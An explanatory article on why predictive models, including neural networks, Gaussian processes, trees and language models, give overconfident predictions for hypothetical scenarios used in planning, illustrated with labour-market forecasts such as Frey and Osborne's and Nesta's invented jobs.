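# Overconfident model predictions about hypothetical scenarios used in planning

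## What it means to ask a model about a situation that does not exist

Planners in government and industry use predictive models to estimate what would happen in situations that have not occurred, such as a new occupation, an untried tax, or an ocean several degrees warmer than today's. A predictive model is a mathematical rule that turns a description of a case into a predicted outcome. Its builders adjust the rule until it reproduces past cases well. The rule produces predictions for imagined cases as easily as for familiar ones, often with the same apparent precision, but the confidence attached to those predictions can be far too high.

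Suppose a labour ministry has to decide whether to pay for training places in an occupation that doesn't exist yet, such as repairing household robots. Its analysts have a model fitted to several hundred existing occupations, using scores for each one's skills and working conditions and a record of whether demand for it rose or fell. They enter the scores they imagine a robot repairer would have, and the model returns a 90% chance that demand will grow. Such a case is plausible, since in 2017 the British foundation Nesta and its partners used a model to create six hypothetical occupations, four for the United States and two for the United Kingdom.

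The model is a function, so it returns a number for any row of scores in the right format. One of the most common designs is the decision tree. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (Kasahara, Peters and Xu, 2026) explains that a tree divides the possible cases into cells and predicts a constant within each, so a case beyond the range of the data falls into the outermost cell. If the programming scores of real occupations run from 0 to 70, a job with a score of 95 gets the tree's prediction for jobs near 70. Language models, by contrast, answer because their developers train them to continue a text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that such a model does not decline to continue by default. Developers can add a refusal or a warning.

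### Inputs, support and extrapolation

The ministry's row of imagined scores is a *hypothetical input*, a description of a situation that has not occurred, built by a person or a program and given to a model to get a prediction. The *training data* are the examples the builders used to fit the model. Their *support* is the region of possible inputs they cover, and *extrapolation* is prediction for an input outside it.

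Support depends on combinations of values as well as single values. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, imagine a medical model whose training patients are between 25 and 60 years old. A 70-year-old patient is clearly outside the support. But if the Hispanic patients in the data are all between 30 and 40, a 50-year-old Hispanic patient is outside it too, even though 50 is an ordinary age in the data. With dozens of measurements per patient, a doctor has little chance of spotting such gaps by eye. The robot repairer could be a similar case, where each score is ordinary but the combination is new.

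Yousefzadeh and Cao count a prediction as extrapolation when the case lies outside the convex hull of the training data, roughly the shape an elastic skin would take if stretched around all the data points. Extrapolation is common by this strict standard, since they found a considerable portion of test cases outside the hull in several standard datasets, including one with more than a million examples. They also warn that a case outside the hull can still resemble the data, and that many predictions there are good. The important facts are how far outside the hull a case lies and in which direction, and there are tests that measure such distances. A language model's training text is too vast for anyone to survey, so locating the hull's boundary takes informed guesswork.

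A prediction also has two parts that can fail separately. The *level* is the predicted outcome as things stand, and the *response* is how much the prediction moves when one input changes. Aboutaleb, Danaf and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities*, illustrate the difference with an example from the economist Susan Athey. Hotels raise their prices in peak season, so high prices and full rooms occur together in the records. A model fitted to those records can estimate quite well how full a hotel is from its published rates. But if a government uses the same model to predict the effect of a luxury tax, the model implies that higher prices will attract more guests. It gets the level right but the sign of the response wrong. This error can occur even at prices well inside the support of the data. Many policy calculations multiply a level by a response,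 as Kasahara and colleagues note, so an accurate level does not make the result correct when the response is wrong.

### Calibration and overconfidence

A model is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct. A model is *overconfident* when its stated confidence is higher than how often it is right.

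Suppose the ministry's model has made 100 forecasts at 90% confidence, one for each of 100 occupations, and ten years later 65 of them have come true. A well-calibrated model would have gotten about 90 right. This model's overconfidence, the stated confidence minus the share of correct forecasts, is 25 percentage points. A ministry that had paid for training in all 100 occupations would have budgeted for ten failures and had 35. If the forecasts were independent and each really had a 90% chance of coming true, bad luck would almost never leave fewer than 80 correct. Forecasts about jobs are not independent, however, because a single recession can spoil dozens of them, and this makes one bad decade weaker evidence against the model.

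A model can be calibrated without being more skilled. If the model had put 65% on each of those 100 forecasts, it would have been calibrated but no better at picking occupations. Calibration also applies to predictions given as ranges. A model's 90% ranges should contain the true value nine times in ten, and if they are too narrow to do so, the model is overconfident.

A wrong answer and an overconfident one are therefore different faults. If the model gives the robot repairer a 55% chance of growth and demand falls, the answer was wrong, but the ministry had fair warning. It would have had no such warning if the model had given 95%. Still, one miss at 95% proves little, and only a run of them shows overconfidence. Getting the level right but the response wrong is a third fault, and it may not show up at all in a calibration score computed on existing occupations.

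### Four kinds of model, four meanings of confidence

The word "confidence" covers several quantities, and which one a planner is looking at depends on the kind of model.

A *classifier* is fitted to labelled cases and sorts new cases into categories. The ministry's model is a classifier, and so is a bank's model of who will default on a credit card payment. A classifier's confidence is a probability, computed from the input by the same rule that gives the category. In most common designs, that computation does not measure how far the input is from the training data.

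Planners also use a language model as a *rater*, giving it a description and a scoring guide and asking for a judgement. The best-known result is the *exposure score*, which rates how far AI could affect the tasks of an occupation. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the policy debate about AI and work to one set of scores from 2023. For that set, human judges and a language model marked which tasks in a US government catalogue of occupations could be done in half the time or less with an AI tool, without loss of quality. Lund and colleagues describe such scores as signals rather than forecasts. When other researchers applied the same scoring guide with three newer models, the average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between raters. A planner who consulted only one of the three would not have seen this disagreement.

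A model's confidence is usually a percentage it writes when the user asks how sure it is. That number is generated text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* argues that it reflects how people express confidence more than how often they are right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. For planning, this average matters less than how the gap changed with difficulty. The models tended to be underconfident on easy questions, but on the hardest version of one task, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34% confidence when the true chance was about 10%. Newer models are more accurate, but greater accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. In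 *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026) compared 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

The confidence a language model states can differ from the probability it computed for the same answer. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word as it writes, and researchers with access to those probabilities can compare them with the percentage it states. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that on a hard ten-option test, the stated percentages were 25 to 60 points higher than the computed probabilities. The models tested were weak, answering less than a third of the questions correctly, so the size of the gap may differ in leading models.

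A language model can also play a *simulated respondent*, answering as a person with a given profile would. An analyst prompts it with hundreds of profiles and counts the replies as though they came from a survey. Confidence here means agreement across repeated runs, so more runs can increase confidence in a wrong estimate. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) illustrate this in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* with a school that wants to know how many of its students could answer a new test question. Suppose the true share is 40%, but the simulated students succeed 60% of the time. With ten simulated students, the usual 95% range runs from about 30% to 90%, which is nearly useless but does contain the true share. With a thousand, the range shrinks to between 57% and 63% and no longer contains it. The extra runs measure the model's own average more precisely, but they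 don't bring the estimate closer to the true share, as a larger sample of real students would.

The last kind is an *emulator*, a model that learns to imitate a physical simulator. Climate simulators compute the atmosphere from physical equations, which takes a lot of computing power. An emulator learns from their output to produce similar results directly. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, say that emulators are roughly a hundred times faster but are limited by their training data. The speed makes it easier to run an *ensemble*, meaning several models or runs given the same question, and to use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Weather services have long done this. A *Fact sheet* from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) describes running many simulations, each with slightly different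 starting conditions and a slightly altered model. Confidence is then judged by the *spread*, the standard deviation of the members around their average. According to ECMWF, a small spread should on average go with an accurate forecast. Weather forecasters can check that relation against the actual weather, but nobody can check it for an ocean warmer than any on record. If all the members learned from the same simulations, they can agree closely because their training data have the same gap.

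### The missing answer key

Builders test a model by holding back some of their data, fitting the model to the rest and counting its errors on the part held back. A good score is evidence about how the model performs on cases that resemble the training data, because the held-back cases come from the same source. Aboutaleb and colleagues state the assumption that new cases must follow the same fixed pattern of inputs and outcomes as the old ones. This assumption can fail when a hypothetical input lies outside the support of the training data, or when an intervention changes the process that produced the data, as the hotel tax does.

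Aboutaleb and colleagues illustrate the first difficulty with a product whose price has never changed much. A curve and a straight line may both fit the recorded sales but predict different sales when a tax pushes the price above any on record. The fitting procedure minimises error only at the recorded prices, so it gives no basis for choosing between the two at higher ones. More records from the same price range do not help. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) states that no amount of data can determine the response outside the region the data cover unless the modeller restricts how the changed quantity enters the model. That restriction has to come from another source, such as economic theory or a law of physics. Some restrictions are very well founded, and extrapolation based on them can be sound. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific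 Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) adds that the observed data alone cannot verify the assumed restriction.

Waiting to see who was right may not work for hypothetical inputs, because the outcome may be a decade away, the government may drop the policy, or the imagined job may never appear in the form the analysts described. Even if a policy goes ahead, planners can observe only what happens with it. To determine its *treatment effect*, the difference an intervention makes compared with no intervention, they also need to know what would have happened without it. The occupations invented in 2017 were imagined for 2030, and no study appears to have scored a model's predictions for invented jobs against later outcomes.

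Researchers therefore turn to similar questions that have known answers. They re-examine old forecasts for real occupations, or compare a model with the results of experiments on real people. Kasahara and colleagues asked how much fuel ships would burn at speeds the ships had not sailed. They had no outcomes to compare with, so they used an engineering formula as their benchmark. Applying what such comparisons show to a job that nobody holds is an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on how similar the cases are.

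### Scenarios and forecasts

Describing situations that do not exist can still be useful. Climate researchers do it constantly, under rules that separate scenarios from forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC 2007) defined a scenario as a coherent and plausible description of a possible future, with no likelihood attached, whereas a forecast gives the outcome its makers consider most likely. EFRAG, a European body that advises on corporate reporting, says the purpose of scenarios is to provide a view of the implications of developments and actions. A ministry can use the robot repairer in the same way, to find out which colleges could teach the job or which safety rules would apply to it, and the exercise remains useful even if the job never appears.

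Official employment projections fall somewhere between the two. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects a specific number of jobs for each occupation ten years ahead. In its *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions*, BLS warns that this precision does not account for the uncertainty of long-term prediction, and suggests that readers look at the direction and relative size of the changes. The projections assume that technology advances at a pace consistent with past experience. BLS also publishes a category of AI exposure for each occupation, which it says is not a forecast of growth or decline. These warnings are on a separate page, so they are lost when someone copies the figures into a spreadsheet.

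## Proofs and arguments: why confidence can stay high far from the data

Some failures on hypothetical scenarios follow from how a model is built, so researchers can establish them without waiting for outcomes. They have proved that, for one very common kind of neural network, confidence climbs towards 100% as inputs move away from the training data. Other models fail differently far from their data. Two further problems can affect any model. Planners tend to choose options that the model rates too highly, and a policy can change the behaviour the model learned from.

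### Neural networks far from their training data

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. In many networks each unit is a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A classifier of this type ends with one score per category, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two categories, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the scores, so equal scores give 50% each.

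Suppose the labour ministry's classifier is a network with a single input x, an index of how much digital skill an occupation needs. Real occupations range from −2 to 2, and the network has learned a logit gap of 0.8x in favour of growing demand. Its confidence in growth is 69% at x = 1 and 83% at x = 2, the edge of the data. For invented occupations, its confidence is 98% at x = 5 and 99.97% at x = 10, higher than for any real occupation.

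*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% as an input is scaled up in almost any direction. Each ReLU is either on or off, and as long as the same units stay on, the classifier's scores are linear functions of the input. Because the network has finitely many units, it divides the possible inputs into finitely many regions, and the same units are on throughout each region. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot re-enter it. Multiplying all of an input's values by a growing factor moves it outward along a straight line, so it eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, every score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the score with the highest rate and the others keeps growing, so that score's probability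 approaches 100%.

The theorem applies only if the units are ReLUs or a close variant and no two categories have scores that respond identically to the inputs within a region. Hein and colleagues think the second condition almost always holds in a normally trained network. The inputs must also be able to grow without limit. Prices can in principle, but pixel brightness and most skill ratings have a maximum, so the theorem does not strictly cover images or a ministry's real occupational scores. Hein and colleagues tested image networks anyway, scaling up random noise until each network was 99.9% confident about it. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. When they cut the values back to the permitted range, all four networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images.

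The proof explains the model's confidence but doesn't establish whether its predictions are accurate. If demand keeps rising with digital skill at the same rate, 98% at x = 5 is well calibrated. But the model would still give 98% if the trend stopped at x = 2, so planners can't use the figure to tell whether the trend continues.

### Repairs and their guarantees

A standard correction for overconfidence on familiar cases is to divide all the scores by a constant. Hein and colleagues point out that this cannot work far from the data, because a gap between scores that grows without limit will still grow without limit after division. Having the model decline to answer when its confidence is low fails for the same reason.

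Hein and colleagues tried to remedy this by mixing the training images with an equal number of noise images and training the network to give every category the same probability on the noise. A stronger version searched near each noise image for the variant that the network classified most confidently, and trained on that instead. For a network that sorts photographs into ten categories, the stronger version cut average confidence on such worst-case noise from 100% to 11%, close to the 10% of a pure guess, without reducing accuracy on ordinary test photographs. But on photographs from a related collection with different categories, average confidence was 76% both before and after. An invented occupation put together from plausible scores probably resembles those photographs more than it resembles noise. The method also doesn't guarantee low confidence, and Hein and colleagues could still raise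 the network's confidence to 99.9% by scaling the noise further.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, guaranteed low confidence far from the training data by adding two density models to a classifier, one for the training data and one for everything else. Where the first density is much lower than the second, the classifier assigns nearly equal probabilities to all categories. The builder can calculate a distance from the training data beyond which no category's probability is more than slightly above an equal share. The builder still has to choose how to measure distance and supply examples of "everything else".

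Another approach is to add a "none of these" category. An ordinary version is not guaranteed to prevent overconfidence, because its score is linear far from the data, like the others, and one of those can grow faster. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) therefore made the extra score depend on the squares of the network's internal values. They proved that confidence in an original category then never approaches 100%. For ReLU networks, they also proved that "none of these" eventually gets the highest score in almost every direction away from the data.

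Bayesian variants average predictions over a range of plausible network weights instead of using only the best-fitting set. Far from the data, the predictions from different weights vary more, which pulls the average towards 50%. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved that with two categories, confidence then levels off below 100%, even if only the last layer is Bayesian. It need not fall to 50%, because the variation grows only in proportion to the gap between the categories' scores. Their follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), adds a source of uncertainty that grows faster than this gap. This guarantees equal probabilities in the limit for any number of categories and barely affects predictions near the data.

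The table applies these formulas to the ministry's network with illustrative settings: scores divided by 4, an extra score of 0.1x² − 3, a standard deviation of 0.4 on the slope of 0.8, and an added variance of 0.02x³.

| Confidence that demand will grow | x = 2 (edge of data) | x = 5 | x = 10 | x = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 83% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| Scores divided by a constant | 60% | 73% | 88% | over 99.99% |
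| Extra category with squared score | 82% | 97% | 73% | about 0% ("none of these" wins) |
| Bayesian weights | 81% | 92% | 95% | 96% |
| Bayesian weights with added uncertainty | 80% | 89% | 89% | 70% |

The three proved repairs in the table all behave as guaranteed in the limit, but at x = 5, well outside the data, they still give between 89% and 97% confidence. Other settings would make confidence fall closer to the data. Rashid and colleagues train their extra category on examples from outside the data for this purpose, but how well that works at moderate distances depends on the examples chosen and has to be measured.

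### Language models and layer normalisation

The theorem of Hein and colleagues does not carry over directly to language models, because their inputs cannot grow without limit. Each word or word fragment comes from a fixed list and enters the network as a fixed row of numbers. Language models also generally use *layer normalisation*, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size. Rashid and colleagues note that networks with this step do not have the problem, because everything computed after it stays within bounds. Bounded scores can still produce 99% confidence in a wrong answer, so the overconfidence that researchers have measured in language models needs its own explanation and evidence.

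Layer normalisation has a similar effect on networks that predict quantities. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single normalised layer in an idealised, infinitely wide network keeps the average prediction bounded at any distance from the data. Without such a layer, some training sets make the average prediction grow without limit. When they fitted small real networks to simple curves, the networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the normalised ones soon flattened out.

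A flat line avoids absurd values, but it implies that further changes in the input have no effect. If the true curve keeps rising, the predicted slope is wrong as soon as the line flattens, and the error in the predicted value grows from there.

### Trees and Gaussian processes

A decision tree's predictions also level off beyond the data, because its outermost cell covers every case there and predicts an average of outcomes in the training data. As Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, a tree can therefore never predict an outcome higher than the highest on record. A tree fitted to ships' fuel use, for instance, predicts no extra fuel for any speed above the fastest in its data. The predictions are often overconfident as well, because an error range computed from the cases in the outermost cell has the same width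 however far the new case lies from the data.

Fitting a straight line within each cell lets the predictions keep changing with the inputs, but Andonovikj and colleagues warn that such lines can extrapolate aggressively and with unjustified confidence. They instead put a Gaussian process in each cell, which takes over gradually as a case moves away from that cell's data, and its prediction ranges widen with distance.

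A *Gaussian process* predicts the outcome of a new case from its similarity to known cases. It weights the known outcomes using a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the outcomes of two cases should agree given the distance between them. The modeller also chooses a *prior*, the prediction and range that apply before there are any data. With the common kernels, similarity fades to nothing as distance grows, so both the prediction and its range return to the prior far from the data.

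This behaviour is cautious, but the kernel determines how far from the data the caution begins. Take a process with one known outcome of 10 and a prior of 0 with a standard deviation of 5. If similarity fades over a distance of about 1, the prediction for a case three units away is 0.1 with a standard deviation of 5. If it fades over a distance of about 10, the prediction for the same case is 9.6 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both versions reproduce the known outcome exactly, so the data cannot be used to choose between them. The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng call this *model dependence*. Some kernels do not bring the prediction back to the prior. Ziomek and colleagues use the fact that an infinitely wide network makes the same average predictions as a Gaussian process with a particular kernel. For plain ReLU networks, that kernel grows with distance, and the predictions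 can grow with it.

### Searching for the best prediction

Planners usually compare many hypotheticals and choose the one with the best prediction, which creates a bias even if each prediction is unbiased. Suppose the ministry has a model predict the benefit of 100 imagined training programmes. None has any real benefit, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of €1 million. On average, the highest prediction will be about €2.5 million. If that programme costs €2 million, a prediction of €2.5 million would lead the ministry to fund it and lose the full €2 million.

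The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their figures for options of equal true value. The average disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The general formula in the notes gives the 2.5 for a hundred.

The proof does not need normally distributed errors. The chosen programme's prediction is at least as high as the truly best programme's, and its true value is no higher. Its prediction must therefore exceed its true value by at least as much as the best programme's prediction exceeds that programme's true value. The predictions are unbiased, so the best programme's excess averages zero, and the chosen programme's excess must average zero or more.

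The curse also means that a model can be calibrated across all the programmes and still be badly overconfident about the winner, which is the one that reaches the minister. In the example, a 90% range extends about €1.64 million either side of each prediction, and about 90 of the 100 ranges contain the true value of zero, as they should. But the winner's range misses zero whenever at least one programme is overestimated by more than €1.64 million, and the chance of that is above 99%.

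Errors are likely to be larger for hypothetical inputs unlike those in the training data. If 50 of the programmes resemble past ones and the other 50 are so novel that the model's errors are three times as large, the programme with the best prediction will almost always be a novel one. Searching for the best prediction therefore tends to lead away from the training data.

Real differences between options weaken the optimizer's curse, though less than first reported. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) identified an error in their simulation. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 given in the original paper. Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years later, still use the old numbers. Errors shared by the options also weaken the curse. If the model overrates every programme by the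 same amount, the error does not change which one the ministry chooses, but the ministry still overestimates what it will get.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that the estimate of value is at fault and the choice itself may still be good. The same bias arises if a ministry picks the better-looking of two programmes in each region and then adds up the predicted benefits. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each prediction towards what planners would have expected without the model. If true benefits vary around zero about as much as the model's errors do, a prediction of €3 million becomes €1.5 million. With the right numbers, this removes the bias entirely. Ben-Haim questions where planners would get those numbers, and programmes unlike any before have no record to supply them. He explores the alternative of setting a minimum acceptable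 result and choosing the option that can withstand the largest errors and still reach it.

### When a policy changes the behaviour behind the data

The hotel model described earlier got the effect of a tax wrong because a hidden cause, the season, moved prices and bookings together. The economist Robert Lucas described a different problem in 1976. A relationship can be real under one policy and disappear under another because people adapt to the new policy. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

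His best-known target was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In a simplified version, unemployment is normally 5% and falls by half a point for every point by which inflation exceeds what people expected. Inflation is usually 2%, and people expect that. In the few years when it jumps to 6%, unemployment drops to 3%. A model fitted to these records predicts 3% unemployment at 6% inflation, which is correct when the jump is a surprise. But if the government holds inflation at 6% permanently, workers and firms come to expect it, and unemployment returns to 5%.

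The 6% figure was within the support of the training data, so a test that measures distance from the data would not flag it. More data from the old regime would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

An early response, *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models*, keeps existing economic models but lets expectations adjust to each policy under study. It simulates different rates of money growth in versions of two models of the US economy. The results depend on the assumption that people form expectations rationally, the kind of outside knowledge that fitting a model to data does not supply on its own.

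Only data can show how much the critique matters in a given case. Keynesian economists doubted that it explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, and looked for evidence that behaviour had shifted when policy changed.

### How often planning questions run into these problems

No theorem shows what share of real planning questions fall where these failures occur. Evidence also suggests that networks are often more cautious on unfamiliar inputs than the proof for ReLU networks might imply. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text, and found that predictions often drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was roughly the best guess for someone who has not seen the input. If 60% of past occupations grew, the ministry's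 model would drift towards predicting a 60% chance of growth. Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to the network's internal signals, which tend to be weaker for unfamiliar inputs, so that the network's built-in constants determine the output.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of input. Hein and colleagues make inputs larger and larger, whereas Kang and colleagues tested inputs that are odd without being large, such as rotated digits or sketches in place of photographs. An ocean five degrees warmer is closer to the first kind, and a job that combines ordinary skills in a new way is closer to the second. The drift can also stop well short of a pure guess. In Hein and colleagues' tests, the ten-category network's average confidence fell only from 95% on familiar photographs to 76% on the related collection. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including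 images altered to mislead the network, and say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur. They also studied inputs with very many values, such as images, so their finding may not hold for a table with a few dozen scores per occupation.

To find out how common the problems are, someone would have to collect the questions that planners put to models and compare each with the model's training data. For the optimizer's curse, they would also need to know how many hypotheticals the analysts tried before choosing one.

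## Published forecasts about jobs, including jobs that do not exist

Researchers have published forecasts about jobs in enough detail for others to examine or repeat them. Most of the outcomes are still unknown, so the evidence of overconfidence is indirect. It comes mainly from models whose forecasts conflict with their own training data or with other models' forecasts for the same occupations.

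### Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations

The Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published the best-known of these forecasts, *The Future of Employment*, in 2013. With a group of machine-learning specialists, they labelled 70 US occupations by hand as automatable or not, choosing ones they felt sure about. They fitted a Gaussian process to these labels, using nine ratings of what each job demands, such as originality and manual dexterity, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. About 47% of US workers were in occupations with a probability above 70%.

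The 702 occupations included the 70 labelled ones, and the model did not always reproduce the labels. The researchers had labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the model gave the job a 94% probability of automation.

Frey and Osborne had allowed for such conflicts. They treated each label as an error-prone measurement of whether a job can be automated, which can't be known until someone does it. The model's prediction could therefore differ from a label if the job's ratings resembled those of jobs with the opposite label. This is a sensible way to handle fallible labels, but the conflict still means that either the researchers mislabelled a job they felt sure about, which casts doubt on their other labels, or the model gave a 94% probability to a wrong answer. Frey and Osborne also held back some labels and found that the model predicted them well, but that test measures agreement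 with the people who did the labelling and can't show what will happen to the jobs.

### A more cautious forecast

Osborne later worked on *The Future of Skills* (Bakhshi, Downing and colleagues, 2017), the study that produced the six hypothetical occupations. The study aimed to predict which occupations in the United States and the United Kingdom would have a larger share of employment in 2030. Nesta carried out the project with the education company Pearson and the Oxford Martin School.

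The training data came from expert workshops in Boston and London in October 2016. In each country the experts labelled 30 occupations in three rounds of ten. They judged whether each occupation's share of employment would rise, stay the same or fall, and rated their certainty from 0 to 9. After a debate they could change their answers. The first ten occupations were random, and a program picked the rest by selecting those its predictions were least certain about. The final model, again a Gaussian process, used 120 ratings of skills, abilities and knowledge from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. It covered 772 occupations in the US and 365 in the UK.

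For real occupations, the forecasts were much less confident than Frey and Osborne's, which had placed most workers near one extreme or the other. Only 9.6% of US workers were in occupations with more than a 70% chance of a rising share, and 18.7% were in occupations with less than a 30% chance. The UK figures were 8.0% and 21.2%. About seven in ten workers in both countries were therefore in occupations that had an uncertain outlook under the model, a finding Bakhshi and colleagues featured prominently in their summary.

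The difference comes partly from the experts' doubts, which the earlier study had not collected, and partly from describing each job with 120 ratings instead of nine. Bakhshi and colleagues explain that the additional ratings make any two jobs less similar, so the model can infer less about one from the label of another. The seven-in-ten figure therefore depends partly on how many ratings the researchers used.

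The 30 labelled occupations span at most 29 dimensions, and the model worked in 120, so almost every other occupation, real or invented, must lie outside their convex hull. By the strict standard of Yousefzadeh and Cao, nearly all of the study's predictions were extrapolations. This is another reason for caution, although many of the jobs may still resemble a labelled one closely enough for a good guess.

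Bakhshi and colleagues tested how much the predictions depended on the experts by replacing their labels with ones computed from past employment trends. The predicted chance of growth for financial clerks was 47 percentage points higher with the trend-based labels. (A caption in the study reverses this difference, but that would make some of the probabilities negative.) Among 12 broad groups of US occupations, the experts' model ranked healthcare practitioners third for growth, while official BLS projections ranked them first. One possible reason the researchers give for the low healthcare results is that few of the 30 labelled occupations were in healthcare.

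In a further test, the model learned from some of the labelled occupations and predicted the labels of the others. It scored 0.95 for the US, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. As in Frey and Osborne's test, the score measures agreement with the experts. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that comparing their predictions with other forecasts does not amount to an evaluation.

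### How a program invented six jobs

To find new occupations, Bakhshi and colleagues had a program search for combinations of ratings with high predicted demand. Starting from each of 50 randomly chosen existing occupations, the program adjusted the 120 ratings step by step to raise the model's best estimate of demand, until no small change raised it further. Many searches ended at nearly the same point, or very close to an existing occupation. The program kept an end point only if it lay at least 0.1 from every existing occupation and every end point already kept. This left the six invented jobs. The technical results list their ratings and the closest real occupations, but give no names or job descriptions.

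| Invented job | Highest-rated features | Closest real occupations include |
|---|---|---|
| US 1 | Customer service, physical strength, service orientation | Animal caretakers, massage therapists, personal care aides |
| US 2 | Building and construction, customer service, physical strength | Construction labourers, painters, roofers |
| US 3 | Engineering and technology, science, written comprehension | Aerospace, electrical and chemical engineers |
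| US 4 | Education and training, oral comprehension, social perceptiveness | Directors of religious education, training specialists |
| UK 1 | Fine arts, originality, design | Artists, window dressers, florists |
| UK 2 | Originality, fluency of ideas, judgement | Catering and bar managers, publicans, retail managers |

The distance rule removes duplicates but does little to ensure novelty. If the ratings run from 0 to 1, a job that differs from an existing one by 0.01 on each of the 120 ratings would pass. The actual distances could be much larger than the minimum, but the study does not report them. Similarity to a real occupation also provides limited reassurance, because the model had labels for only 30 real occupations. An invented job could closely resemble roofing and still be far from anything the experts had judged.

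### How confident the 2017 study could be

Bakhshi and colleagues write that the invented jobs are "almost certain" to gain a larger share of employment, and refer to the search procedure for the formal meaning of that phrase. The procedure finds points where the model's best estimate is higher than at any point nearby, but the estimate at such a peak can still be modest. The procedure contains no probability and does not account for how uncertain the estimate is. The study gives no probability or error range for any of the six jobs.

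The probabilities for similar real jobs were well short of certainty. Animal care had the highest average of any US occupational group, at 80%. The group that includes personal care aides averaged 68%, and engineers averaged 72%. A single occupation can score higher than its group's average, and so can a point between occupations. But searching for the highest estimates also tends to select ones that are too high, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

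It is also unclear what a growing share means for a job that nobody holds. The current share is zero, so it rises if the job appears at all. It is harder to predict whether the job will appear, and the training data contain no information about this because every occupation the experts labelled already existed. At best, the model can estimate how the experts would have judged such a job if it existed.

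In the study's summary, Bakhshi and colleagues claim that the method can "predict with some confidence what kinds of new jobs may come into existence". Nesta repeated this claim when it presented the six jobs to the public, but the published results do not support it. The predictions may still prove right, since demand for care work or engineering could easily grow, but the study gives planners no way to judge how likely that is. Its discussion of limitations does not mention the invented jobs.

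The six jobs could still be useful as scenarios for thinking about which skills might combine in new ways, but Bakhshi and colleagues also used them as evidence. They argued that two of the four US jobs could be middle-skill work, and called this another rejoinder to the view that such work will disappear.

### What happens if workers learn a new skill

For each skill, Bakhshi and colleagues also calculated how much predicted demand changed when the skill's rating rose by one unit. They interpret this as the increase in demand to expect if, for instance, a policy raised that skill. For US business and financial occupations, the ratings with the most negative effect include mathematics and knowledge of economics and accounting, so a literal reading implies that teaching accountants more accounting would reduce demand for them.

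A more likely explanation is that the model learned from differences between occupations. For the US, it predicted poor prospects for financial clerks and financial specialists, who presumably score high on accounting, so it may have associated accounting knowledge with decline. Even if these occupations do shrink, that does not mean training would make them shrink faster. The hotel model had the same fault. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that a large effect on this measure is not enough to show that a skill is important, because an average can hide differences between occupations, but this caution does not address cause and effect.

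### Language models as raters

More recent work on jobs and AI often starts from exposure scores produced by language models. The 3.6-fold gap between three models mentioned earlier comes from *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* by Yin, Vu and Persico (2026). They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same task descriptions and the scoring guide behind the 2023 scores, then compared the results with each other and with the original GPT-4 scores.

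Accounts of this study differ on what its main result measures. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin writes that the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14% to 51%. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives the same range for the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. The working paper's abstract refers to mean exposure, and *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) also reports the range as a mean, from 0.14 to 0.51.

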